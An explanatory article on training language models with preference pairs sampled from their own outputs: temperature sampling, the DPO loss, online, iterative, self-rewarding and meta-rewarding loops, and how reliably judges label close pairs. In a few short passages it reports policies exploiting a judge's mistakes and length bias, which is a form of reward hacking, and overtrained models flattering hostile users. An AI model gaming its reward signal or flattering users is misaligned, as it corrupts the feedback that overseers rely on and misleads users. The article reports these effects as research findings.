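# Preference Pairs Generated from a Model's Own Random Variation

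## What is a self-generated preference pair, and how does a model learn from it?

Preference training adjusts a generative model, such as a chatbot's language model or an image generator, using comparisons between outputs. A judge marks one of two outputs for the same prompt as better, and a training algorithm then makes that output more probable relative to the other. Developers do this late in training, after the model has learned from a large body of text and had some training in following instructions. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says these methods apply mainly to style and to subtle preferences that are hard to put a number on. A short poem about a goldfish, for example, has no right answer the way a sum does, so a comparison may be the only feedback anyone can give.

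A self-generated preference pair is two outputs for the same prompt, both sampled from the model in training or a recent version of it, with one labelled chosen and the other rejected by a judge. The model itself is the most convenient source of outputs to compare. Generative models choose their outputs partly at random, so submitting the same prompt twice usually produces two different results. Researchers call the model in training the policy, a term from reinforcement learning that here means a probability distribution over everything the model might output for a given prompt.

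### Where the difference between two answers comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, a neural network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary (*Read the Room Before Your Model Generates*, 2026). A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentials. The program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the step with the longer text as input.

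A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters. If $q(v)$ is the probability of token $v$, then a temperature $t$ replaces it with

$$q_t(v) = \frac{q(v)^{1/t}}{\sum_u q(u)^{1/t}},$$

the form that *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) gives. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At temperature 1 nothing changes. At 0.5 they become about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, so the favourite gains, and at 2 they flatten to about 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26. As the temperature approaches zero the most probable token takes everything and the model gives the same answer each time, which is useless for making pairs. High temperatures have their own trouble. Even at temperature 1, according to *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026), the long tail of very improbable tokens occasionally supplies one that derails the text, and many systems therefore cut the tail off before drawing.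 When developers sample several answers in order to select among them, Lambert puts the common range at 0.7 to 1.0.

Small amounts of chance at each token compound quickly over a whole answer. If each token in a hundred-token answer had a probability of 0.8, the chance of drawing that exact answer would be about two in ten billion. Each drawn token also becomes part of the input to every later step, so one different word near the start can change the rest of the answer.

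Suppose someone asks a model how to keep a pot of basil alive on a kitchen windowsill. One sampled answer might read, "Give it your sunniest window and water it when the top of the soil feels dry. Pinch off the tips every week so that it grows bushy, and remove any flowers." Another might read, "Put it in your sunniest window and water it when the top inch of soil is dry. Pick from the top, not the bottom, and turn the pot now and then so that it grows evenly."

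Both answers came from the same prompt and the same model weights, and only the random draws differed. The first has the useful point about flowers, and the second is more exact about the soil. Many readers would have no preference, but a judge that must pick a winner will pick one, and the training algorithm will treat it as the better answer.

### Who picks the winner

The judge was originally a person, and often still is. Lambert puts the 2026 price of one human comparison at a dollar or more, while a label from a strong language model costs less than a cent. Training that uses hundreds of thousands of pairs therefore tends to use a learned judge.

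One kind of judge is the reward model, which gives each output a numerical score. Developers usually build it by adding a small scoring layer to a language model and fitting the scores to human comparisons. Another is an ordinary language model that receives both answers and a written instruction, and picks one answer. The probabilities it assigns to the two options can also be used to measure its confidence. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) trained on the probabilities that its judge gave to the options "(A)" and "(B)", which worked much better than rounding them to a win or loss. The third option is to have the policy judge its own answers, which is called self-rewarding.

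All of these make mistakes, and the kind of mistake matters more than the number. Label noise is random error, much of which cancels out over many pairs. Judge bias is systematic error, such as favoring longer answers, and adding more pairs doesn't reduce it. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. If that is right, AI labels will do better than human ones on consistency checks but may still be riskier to train on.

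### From scores to a probability of winning

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

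The logistic function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of 0.2 gives 0.55, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score doesn't change it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

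To train a reward model, developers adjust its scores to make the comparisons that people actually made as probable as possible under the formula. This means minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}}))$ averaged over the data. The formula only approximates human judgement, because it implies that errors vanish when one option is far better, but people still make mistakes. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, which gives even the most lopsided comparison a 5% chance of coming out wrong.

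The reward margin is the difference between the judge's scores for the two outputs. It is easy to confuse with the quality gap, the true difference in quality, which nobody observes directly. For the two basil answers, the quality gap is probably close to zero, but the reward margin could still be sizeable.

### The DPO loss

For several years, using such scores meant reinforcement learning, with up to four models in memory at once: the policy, a frozen copy of it, the reward model, and a model that estimates future reward (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a shorter method, DPO, which trains the policy directly on the pairs.

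Their derivation begins with the aim of the older method, which is to maximise the average reward minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for drifting away from a frozen reference model (normally the policy as it stood before this training). That problem has an exact solution. The best policy $\pi^*$ takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and rescales so that everything sums to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

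$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\,h^*(x,y) + \log Z(x)\,\big],$$

where $h^*(x,y)$ is the natural logarithm of a ratio: the best policy's probability for the answer, divided by the reference model's.

The rescaling term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, far too many to compute. But it depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains contains nothing but the probabilities of two answers under two models, all of which a computer can work out. Treating the policy's own probabilities as the unknowns to fit yields the DPO loss:

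$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(h_w - h_l)\big)\big], \qquad h_w = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x),$$

with $h_l$ defined in the same way for $y_l$.

Here $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with adjustable parameters $\theta$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of pairs. The log-ratios $h_w$ and $h_l$ each compare the policy with the reference model on one answer. A log-ratio is zero when both models assign the answer the same probability, and $+1$ when the policy's probability is about 2.7 times the reference model's.

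Training moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss, which is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\, w\, \big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big], \qquad w = \sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w),$$

where $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction of steepest increase and $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are $\beta$ times the two log-ratios. The bracket contains a push up on the chosen answer's probability and a push down on the rejected one's. The weight $w$ sets the strength of the push, which is greatest when the policy still ranks the pair the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weight training could wreck the model's output.

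With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss starts at $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ and the weight at 0.5, because the policy equals the reference model and both log-ratios are zero. If training moves the log-ratio to $+1$ for the chosen answer and $-1$ for the rejected one, the argument of the logistic function becomes $0.1 \times 1 - 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.2$. The loss is then $-\log \sigma(0.2) \approx -\log 0.55 \approx 0.60$, and the weight is $\sigma(-0.2) \approx 0.45$. The odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one have grown by a factor of more than seven, but the weight has barely fallen. It would fall to 0.05 only if the two log-ratios were about 29 apart. An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so in a hundred-token answer a gap that large takes only a modest change to each token's log-probability. With $\beta = 0.5$, log-ratios of $+1$ and $-1$ would already have cut the weight to 0.27.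 A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model because the weight falls sooner.

This loss doesn't include the judge's reward margin, so a pair the judge could barely tell apart initially gets the same weight as one with an obvious winner. The loss also depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so it can fall while both answers become less probable, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. Lambert notes that this often happens in practice.

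### The policy's own samples and other people's

The formula does not require the policy to have written the answers. Rafailov and colleagues describe a procedure that samples both answers from the reference model, but add that in practice one would rather reuse a public dataset. *DCRM* (2025) documents that many such datasets pair answers from two different people or two different models. Researchers call pairs on-policy when the answers come from the policy being trained, and *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) also includes answers from a recent checkpoint of it. Online DPO generates new pairs throughout training, so it needs a judge throughout as well. A less demanding compromise is to generate one large batch before training starts or resumes.

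In theory, the source of the pairs should matter. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that, in an idealised setting, a DPO step raises an answer's probability when its true win rate exceeds the rate implied by the policy's current log-ratios. An answer that never appears in the data gets no update in that setting. In real networks, similar sentences share parameters, so training on one answer can also change the probability of others. When Kim and colleagues trained on a single pair, an answer close in meaning to the winner also became more probable, while the probabilities of unrelated answers hardly changed. Still, much of the training on pairs from elsewhere adjusts the probability of text that the policy would seldom write. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based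 LM* (2025) reports a comparison over 2,000 prompts in which every starting policy gave higher probability to its own samples than to those in a public dataset.

Experiments partly support training a model on its own answers. In *CroCo* (2026), EuroLLM-9B trained on pairs of its own answers beat the baseline in 10 of 14 settings. When the process was repeated with answers from another model, aya-3B, gains never exceeded 1.7 points, and scores often stayed flat or fell slightly. However, Lambert reports that the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models released in 2025, took every chosen answer from a large outside model and every rejected answer from a tiny one, on the theory that a clear difference between the answers matters more than who wrote them. Self-generated pairs stay close to what the model being trained would write, but the two answers in a pair may not differ clearly.

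### Origins

Learning from comparisons of a policy's own behaviour predates chatbots. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of a program playing Atari games or controlling a simulated robot, and trained the program on a reward fitted to their choices. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a backflip. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to text, with 64,832 comparisons of summaries, some sampled from the current policy and others from earlier models or human writers. Bai and colleagues then used a model instead of people to compare responses for harmlessness, but kept human labels for helpfulness. Their assistant wrote two responses to each of 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, and a second model chose between them according to a written principle drawn at random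 from a list of 16. Reinforcement learning then started from the same assistant, because the team suspected that a model trained to compare responses works best on the kind of text it was trained on.

By 2023, the two answers, the label and the training step could all come from machines, but two questions remained open. The first was whether a judge could detect the difference between two random draws and whether a person would care about it. Stiennon's researchers agreed with one another on only 73% of summary comparisons, even though their pairs often came from quite different sources. The second was whether the judge's mistakes cancel out or accumulate when the policy trained in one round writes the pairs for the next. Bai and colleagues had an early warning on this point. Policies that they trained too long against the AI-labelled preferences sometimes responded to hostile prompts by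 telling users that they were valid, valued and cared for.

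## How do the main training loops make and label the pairs?

Between late 2023 and mid-2024, several research groups built training loops in which the policy writes both answers in every pair. The loops repeat the same cycle of sampling, judging and training, usually with the DPO loss. They differ mainly in what judges the answers and how much the policy trains before writing new ones.

### Online DPO

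The cycle can be as short as a single training step. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, built a loop of this kind, which with the DPO loss becomes online DPO:

1. Draw a prompt from a fixed list.
2. Sample two answers to it from the current policy, at temperature 0.9.
3. Ask a separate language model which answer is better. Ask again with the answers in the opposite order and average the results, because such judges often favour one position.
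4. Update the policy at once with the DPO loss, and return to step 1.

The judge and the reference model stay frozen. The reference model is a copy of the policy taken after supervised fine-tuning, which means training on example answers. Each step processes 128 prompts together and builds its pairs from new answers by the latest version of the policy.

The policy's parameters now affect the loss through both the answers that are sampled and the probabilities that the loss compares. Guo and colleagues compute the gradient only through the probabilities and treat the two answers as fixed data, which keeps the update as simple as in ordinary DPO.

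The main experiments used PaLM 2-XS, a small version of a 2023 Google language model, as the policy and the much larger PaLM 2-L as the judge. For comparison, the team trained the same policy with offline DPO on a fixed set of human-labelled pairs. Human raters then compared the outputs of the online and offline policies. On summaries of Reddit posts, online DPO won 64% of the comparisons and lost 8%, and the rest were ties. It won 59% and lost 20% on requests for help, and won 60% and lost 4% on prompts that test for harmful answers. The offline policy also overfitted. On summaries, its win rate against the starting model dropped sharply at about 3,500 steps, while the online policy overtook it at about 4,000 and kept improving.

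This comparison changed both the answers and the labels, so we can't conclude from it that fresh samples alone are better. An experiment with smaller judges helps separate the two effects. Gemini Pro, another Google model, evaluated the resulting summaries. The online policy won 82% of its comparisons with offline DPO when its training judge was PaLM 2-L, 47% when it was the mid-sized PaLM 2-S, and 36% when it was PaLM 2-XS, which is the same size as the policy. Human raters gave the policy trained with the PaLM 2-XS judge 3.41 out of 5, about the same as the 3.46 for offline DPO. On this task, fresh samples with a weak judge were no better than old samples with human labels, and much of the original gain seems to have come from the strong judge.

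A judge weaker than the policy can still be useful. When PaLM 2-XS judged the answers of the larger PaLM 2-S on requests for help, the trained policy won 59% of its comparisons with offline DPO. Guo and colleagues point out that choosing between two answers is easier than writing one.

They also tried a reward model in place of the prompted judge. The resulting policy won fewer than 30% of its comparisons with the policy trained with PaLM 2-L as the judge. They attribute this to the reward model having learned from older answers, which makes it less reliable as the policy's answers change.

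Online DPO made the answers longer, so the judge and the raters may have been rewarding length. But raters still scored the online policy's summaries higher than other policies' summaries of similar length. Length was also easy to control through the judge's instructions. Asking the judge to favour short answers cut the average from about 120 tokens to 90, and asking for very short ones cut it to 40. Quality fell from 4.08 to 3.72 and then to 3.26, just above the starting model's 3.19.

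The method needs many judgements. Guo and colleagues saw visible changes in behaviour after about 2,000 steps, or 256,000 pairs. At a dollar per comparison, human labels for those pairs would cost about $256,000. A later paper, *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), objects to the reliance on win-or-lose labels and has the AI judge score each answer instead. Scores record how far apart two answers are in quality and make it practical to rank more than two.

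### Iterative DPO with a reward model

Developers can also generate and score a large batch of answers, train on the resulting pairs as they would on an ordinary dataset, and only then sample again. Xu, Lee and colleagues introduced this procedure as Iterative DPO in *Some things are more CRINGE than others* (2023). They first trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on human-labelled pairs. The trained model then wrote four answers to each of 20,000 new prompts, and a fixed reward model picked the best and worst answer to each. A second round of training, on both the old and new pairs, raised the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model from 50.2% to 53.6%.

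Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, published a fuller recipe, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as the policy:

1. Train a reward model on public preference data, then freeze it.
2. Take 20,000 prompts and sample several answers to each from the current policy, half at temperature 1.0 and half at 0.7. (The paper gives the number of answers as 8 in one place and 16 in another.)
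3. Score every answer with the reward model. Mark the highest-scoring one as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, and drop the pair if they are identical.
4. Add the new pairs to those from earlier rounds and train the latest policy on them with DPO.
5. Return to step 2 with new prompts, for three rounds in all.

The reference model in every round is the original supervised model, so the DPO loss measures how far the policy has moved since the beginning, not just since the last round.

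A reward model suits this loop because it scores each answer separately, so 16 answers need only 16 scores, whereas comparing every pair would take 120 comparisons. Pairing the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers gives the widest reward margin, although other rules for choosing among many samples may work better.

Fresh rounds matter because the policy can move far from the starting model. Dong and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment in which the trained policy's probability for an answer was on average more than $e^{25}$ (about 70 billion) times the starting model's. Pairs collected before training would cover little of what such a policy writes.

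Dong and colleagues tested the resulting model on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 prompts on which a version of GPT-4 compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. The length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the evaluator's bias toward long answers, was 10.2% for the supervised model, 22.5% for the model trained with offline DPO, and 31.3% for the model trained with three rounds of iterative DPO. The iterative model's scores on tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge were close to the offline model's.

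These win rates depend on the evaluator's configuration, though. The same final policy scored 37.2% when the team changed that configuration, so comparisons within one study are much more reliable than comparisons between studies. Another version of the policy reached 44.8% on the benchmark, but its scores on academic tests dropped significantly, and the team did not present it as their main model.

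Having the policy write new pairs during training seems to help, though a moderate delay between writing the answers and training on them seems to do little harm. In *BPO* (2024), adding one extra phase of data collection raised the win rate against human-written summaries from 72.0% to 80.2%. That experiment also changed the training objective to keep the policy close to the model that had written the answers, so the fresh data may not account for the whole gain. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) tested the effect of fresh data more directly, by varying how often the model that writes the answers receives the latest training updates. Fully online DPO did far better than offline DPO, and a "semi-online" version with less frequent updates came close to the fully online one.

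Generating and labelling responses takes resources even when rounds are infrequent. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) also finds that iterative DPO consistently beats offline DPO, and identifies these resource demands as its main drawback.

### Self-Rewarding Language Models

A frozen reward model can't improve while the policy does. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, tried to remove that limit by having the policy judge its own answers, hoping its judgments would improve along with its answers.

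The team began with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, and two small seed datasets from Open Assistant, a public collection of human-written conversations. The first set had 3,200 requests with good answers, and the second had 1,630 examples of how to judge an answer. Open Assistant contains human rankings but no written assessments, so the team had a model write assessments with scores and kept those whose scores put the answers in the same order as the human rankings.

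The scoring prompt asks the model to award up to five points, one for each of these criteria:

- The answer is relevant and gives some information.
- It covers a substantial part of the question.
- It answers the basic elements of the question in a useful way.
- It is clear, well organised and written from an AI assistant's perspective.
- It shows expert knowledge, fits the user's request and contains nothing superfluous.

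The model writes a short justification and then the total. Before any training on how to judge, a model using this prompt agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs, compared with 26.6% when the prompt instead described five levels of quality and asked the model to pick one. The second figure is probably so far below half because many scores were tied.

Each round then proceeds as follows:

1. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts in the style of the seed examples.
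2. The current policy samples four answers to each prompt, at temperature 0.7.
3. The same policy scores each answer three times with the five-point prompt, and the program averages the scores.
4. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one. If their scores are equal, the program discards the pair.
5. DPO on these pairs produces the next policy, which is also the next judge.

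The paper counts three iterations, but the first is only supervised training on the seed data. Self-generated pairs enter in the second and third.

| | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Supervised, on seed data | DPO on 3,964 pairs written and judged by the iteration 1 model | DPO on 6,942 pairs written and judged by the iteration 2 model |
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
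| Agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

The win rate doubled, but the answers became 2.3 times as long, and this version of the win rate doesn't correct for length. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain some of the gain. They also judged answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model wrote each answer, and found the same trend across iterations. But long answers can impress people too, so the gain may still be partly due to length.

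Most of the improvement in the model's judging came from the human seed data. A model trained only on the 3,200 example answers agreed with human rankings 65.1% of the time. Adding the judging examples raised this to 78.7%, and two rounds of self-generated pairs added three more percentage points, although none of those pairs taught judging directly. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model judged better because it had become better at following instructions in general, and judging is one such task. However, the test used answers written by people, and two samples from one model may be harder to tell apart.

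The loop was not quite self-contained either. The team decided when to stop DPO by saving a copy of the policy every 200 steps and having Claude 2, a stronger model from Anthropic, compare each copy's answers with those of the previous copy. This check guarded against the worst effects of training for too long.

The gains were also uneven across tasks. Mathematics and logical reasoning barely improved on AlpacaEval. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, the score fell from 60.3% after the first iteration to 57.7% after the third, and on a test of factual questions it fell from 35.5% to 31.9%. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the seed prompts, which contain few tasks of that kind. They think the method mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows.

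In a side experiment, the team trained the model to imitate only its own high-scoring answers, and performance did not improve. It improved only when the model could also learn from how those answers differed from rejected ones.

Yuan and colleagues call their results preliminary. They ran three iterations in one setting and expect the improvement to level off in practice. They did not evaluate safety or establish whether the policy could learn to exploit patterns in its own judging. Because language models served as both the training judge and the main evaluator, some of the measured progress might reflect biases the two share.

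### Training the judge as well

According to Wang and colleagues, self-rewarding is vulnerable because the judge can stop improving, at which point its feedback stops being informative and the policy begins to exploit its mistakes. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), by researchers at Meta, Berkeley and New York University, adds a second kind of preference pair to train the judge. Each of these pairs consists of two judgements of the same answer, which also differ only because of random sampling.

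The loop uses an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in every role:

1. The policy samples seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts.
2. It writes 11 judgements of each answer, using the same five-point scale as Yuan and colleagues. The average score decides which answers form the pair.
3. For each prompt, the program finds the answer whose 11 scores vary most. The model then acts as a "meta-judge" and compares the judgements of that answer two at a time, in both orders.
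4. The program turns the wins and losses into Elo ratings. The judgement with the highest rating becomes the chosen one, and the judgement with the lowest becomes the rejected one.
5. DPO trains the model on both the pairs of answers and the pairs of judgements.

The researchers ran four rounds, but used pairs of judgements only in the first two.

To stop answers from growing longer, they also changed the selection rule in step 2. The program now chooses the shortest answer among those with scores close to the maximum and rejects the longest among those close to the minimum. For example, if the scores for one prompt run from 3 to 5 and "close" means within 10% of that range, the shortest answer scoring 4.8 or more wins. Average length stayed at about 2,000 characters throughout.

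The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9% for the original model to 39.4% after four rounds. Self-rewarding with the same length rule reached 35.5%, so training the judge appears to add about four points. But almost all of that difference emerged in the last round, which used no pairs of judgements. After three rounds, the scores were 35.5% with judge training and 34.9% without it. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark with harder prompts, the final scores were 29.1% and 27.3%, each with an uncertainty of about two points either way. Together, these results are modest evidence that training the judge helps.

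Meta-rewarding improved the model's judging only slightly when measured directly. The researchers collected 170 pairs of the original model's answers on which GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict. The original model agreed with GPT-4 on 56% of them. Agreement was 57% after four rounds of meta-rewarding and 53% after four rounds of self-rewarding.

The meta-judge also became biased towards high scores. When two judgements gave different scores, it initially favoured the higher score 63% of the time, but after one round of training it did so 98% of the time. Training on those choices raised the judge's average score from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to separate good answers from better ones. The meta-judge also came to favour whichever judgement appeared first, and the researchers say this held back further progress in the third round.

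Using a separate 34-billion-parameter reward model to choose the answers in the first round gave a lower win rate (24.6%) than using the judgements of the model being trained (27.9%). The researchers suspect that the reward model favoured long answers.

### The DPO implicit reward

A model that has already gone through DPO contains a ready-made judge that needs no scoring prompt. After training, one can use the formula for reward from the derivation of DPO to score any new answer:

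$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

This is the implicit reward, which measures how far training has raised the probability of an answer. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ again drops out.

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, and training has raised the log-probability of one answer from −80 to −76 and that of another from −70 to −69. The first answer scores 0.4 and the second 0.1, so the first is labelled the preferred answer, even though the trained model is about 1,100 times more likely to write the second. A high score means an answer resembles those preferred in earlier training data, whatever its overall probability.

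Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, built a loop around this score:

1. Start with a policy that has been through DPO, and keep the reference model from that training.
2. Sample 16 answers to each prompt from the current policy.
3. Compute each answer's implicit reward and subtract a penalty proportional to its length. Choose the highest-scoring answer and reject the lowest-scoring one.
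4. Mix the new pairs with some of the original preference data.
5. Train with DPO, using the policy from the start of the round as the reference model.
6. Return to step 2. The implicit reward now compares the new policy with the previous one.

Both models in the judging formula change after every round, so only the original preference data stays fixed. The researchers included it because a policy that learns only from its own scores may keep reinforcing what it already favours and forget the rest. In tests with Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter open model, an equal mix of original and new data worked best.

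Without the length penalty, the chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. The researchers searched for the penalty that brought this difference closest to zero, which left the chosen answers 21 characters shorter on average.

Two rounds raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 12.7% to 20.7% for Zephyr and from 18.2% to 27.6% for a Llama 3 model. Yuan and colleagues' method of prompting a model to score its own answers gave 14.1% for Zephyr and 21.8% for the Llama model. More offline DPO on the original data helped the Llama model slightly but reduced Zephyr's win rate to 5.0% in the second round.

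The implicit reward may not be a much better judge than a scoring prompt, because most of its advantage in the researchers' own experiment with Zephyr depended on correcting for length. After one round, Zephyr reached 19.0% with the full method and 15.4% with the scoring prompt. With the implicit reward alone, without the length penalty or the original data, it reached only 13.3%. Adding just the penalty raised this to 18.9%.

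Chen and colleagues also compared the judge, the implicit reward, with GPT-4o's labels on 500 pairs of the policy's answers. It agreed with 69.8% of the labels. A separate reward model trained from the same starting point on the same preference data agreed with 62.4%, and one trained on 555,000 comparisons agreed with 65.6%. The implicit reward probably had an advantage, because the loop had made these pairs by picking the answers with the highest and lowest adjusted implicit rewards.

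The loop depends on a good first round of DPO, since a poor implicit reward would misdirect every later round. Chen and colleagues saw no continuous improvement beyond three rounds. The implicit reward may also work less well on answers unlike those in its training data, as the title of *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) indicates. The approach has still spread to image generation, where *SAIL* (2026) describes it as especially attractive because good preference data is harder to collect and a single reward model often misses some aspects of quality.

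### Self-generated pairs in current post-training

Post-training is everything developers do to a model after it has learned from a large body of text. According to *WildTrace* (2026), modern post-training typically combines supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, also learns from random variation among a model's own answers but doesn't form pairs.

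*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes how GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt from the current policy and gives each answer a weight, called its advantage, based on how its score compares with the group average. If four answers score 2, 4, 5 and 9, the average is 5, so training makes the last answer more probable and the first two less probable, and leaves the third's probability roughly unchanged. Best-against-worst pairing would use only the 9 and the 2. GRPO therefore gets some information from every answer, but it needs numerical scores, while labeling a pair only requires choosing the better answer. GRPO also removes the need for a model that estimates future reward.

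Training on pairs and training on groups may give similar results. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, fully online DPO, which uses pairs, performed about as well as GRPO, which uses groups. The experiments covered tasks with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics, and open-ended tasks without checkable answers. Training on only one kind of task gave limited gains on the other and sometimes worsened performance on it, while training on a mixture improved both. Fresh answers and the kinds of tasks the reward covers seem to matter more than whether the algorithm uses pairs or groups.

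Some laboratories report training production models on self-generated pairs. The *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese company 01.AI, describes a stage of offline DPO followed by two rounds on the model's own answers. In each round, the latest model generated 16 answers per prompt, and a reward model selected a pair. 01.AI calls this online training, although it is closer to the iterative DPO of Dong and colleagues. Because the pairs were fixed before each round of training, the developers could compute the reference model's probabilities once and store them instead of keeping that model in memory.

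A more recent example is *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral AI's technical report on a family of small models. The developers used online DPO with a reward model for the versions that answer directly. For the reasoning versions, which write out their thinking first, they used online DPO as a final stage after reinforcement learning to improve conversation and instruction-following. They removed the thinking before the reward model scored each output, so the pairs were labeled based only on the answer a user would see.

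Some models trained with DPO, such as Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, did not generate their own pairs. Mistral trained its reasoning models first with reinforcement learning and then on self-generated pairs, which targeted the qualities that users notice in conversation.

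## Can a judge tell which of two samples from one model is better?

All of these training loops rely on the answer marked as chosen usually being the better one. That is hard to guarantee when both answers come from the same policy, because they tend to be similar in content, style and quality. Even a good judge can produce unreliable labels if its errors are about as large as the differences between the answers.

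### How accuracy depends on the size of the difference

A simple model illustrates the problem. Suppose that the true quality of a policy's answers to one prompt follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation $s$. The judge's score for each answer is the true quality plus an independent random error, also normal, with standard deviation $t$. If we draw two answers at random, the probability that the better one gets the higher score is

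$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arctan(s/t)}{\pi}.$$

The reward margin is $D + E$, where $D$ is the quality gap and $E$ is the difference between the judge's two errors. The label is correct when the margin has the same sign as $D$. If $D$ and $E$ are each divided by their standard deviation and plotted as a point on a plane, every direction from the centre is equally likely. The first answer is better in half of the plane, or 180 degrees. Within that half, the label is correct unless $E$ is negative and outweighs $D$, so the correct directions span 90 degrees plus $\arctan(s/t)$. Dividing this span by 180 degrees ($\pi$ radians) gives the formula.

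If the true variation $s$ equals the judge's error $t$, the judge labels 75% of pairs correctly. The figure is about 65% if $s$ is half of $t$, and about 58% if it is a quarter. To reach 90%, $s$ has to be about three times $t$.

A judge that does well on a public dataset can do much worse inside a training loop. Suppose it labels 90% of pairs correctly when the answers come from a mixture of strong and weak models. If a single policy's answers vary only a sixth as much in quality and the judge's errors stay the same size, it will label about 65% of that policy's pairs correctly.

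Real judges don't fit this error model exactly. Errors that affect both answers equally cancel out, so overrating bulleted lists doesn't change a judge's choice when both answers are bulleted lists. Two samples from one policy share many such features, which may make the judge's effective error smaller than it would be on answers from different models. The error model also treats all error as label noise, but some of it is judge bias.

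### Accuracy on answers that people found close

In 2023, while building the chat version of Llama 2, Meta measured how a reward model's accuracy falls as the difference between two answers shrinks. Its annotators wrote prompts, picked the better of two answers, and said how strongly they preferred it. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and tested each on new comparisons for the same quality. The table gives the share of pairs on which the reward model agreed with the annotator.

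| Annotator's rating of the winner | Helpfulness reward model | Safety reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

Both reward models did little better than chance on the closest pairs. Meta sampled each pair from two variants of the model and varied the temperature to make the answers differ. Two samples from a single variant at one temperature would probably be close in quality more often.

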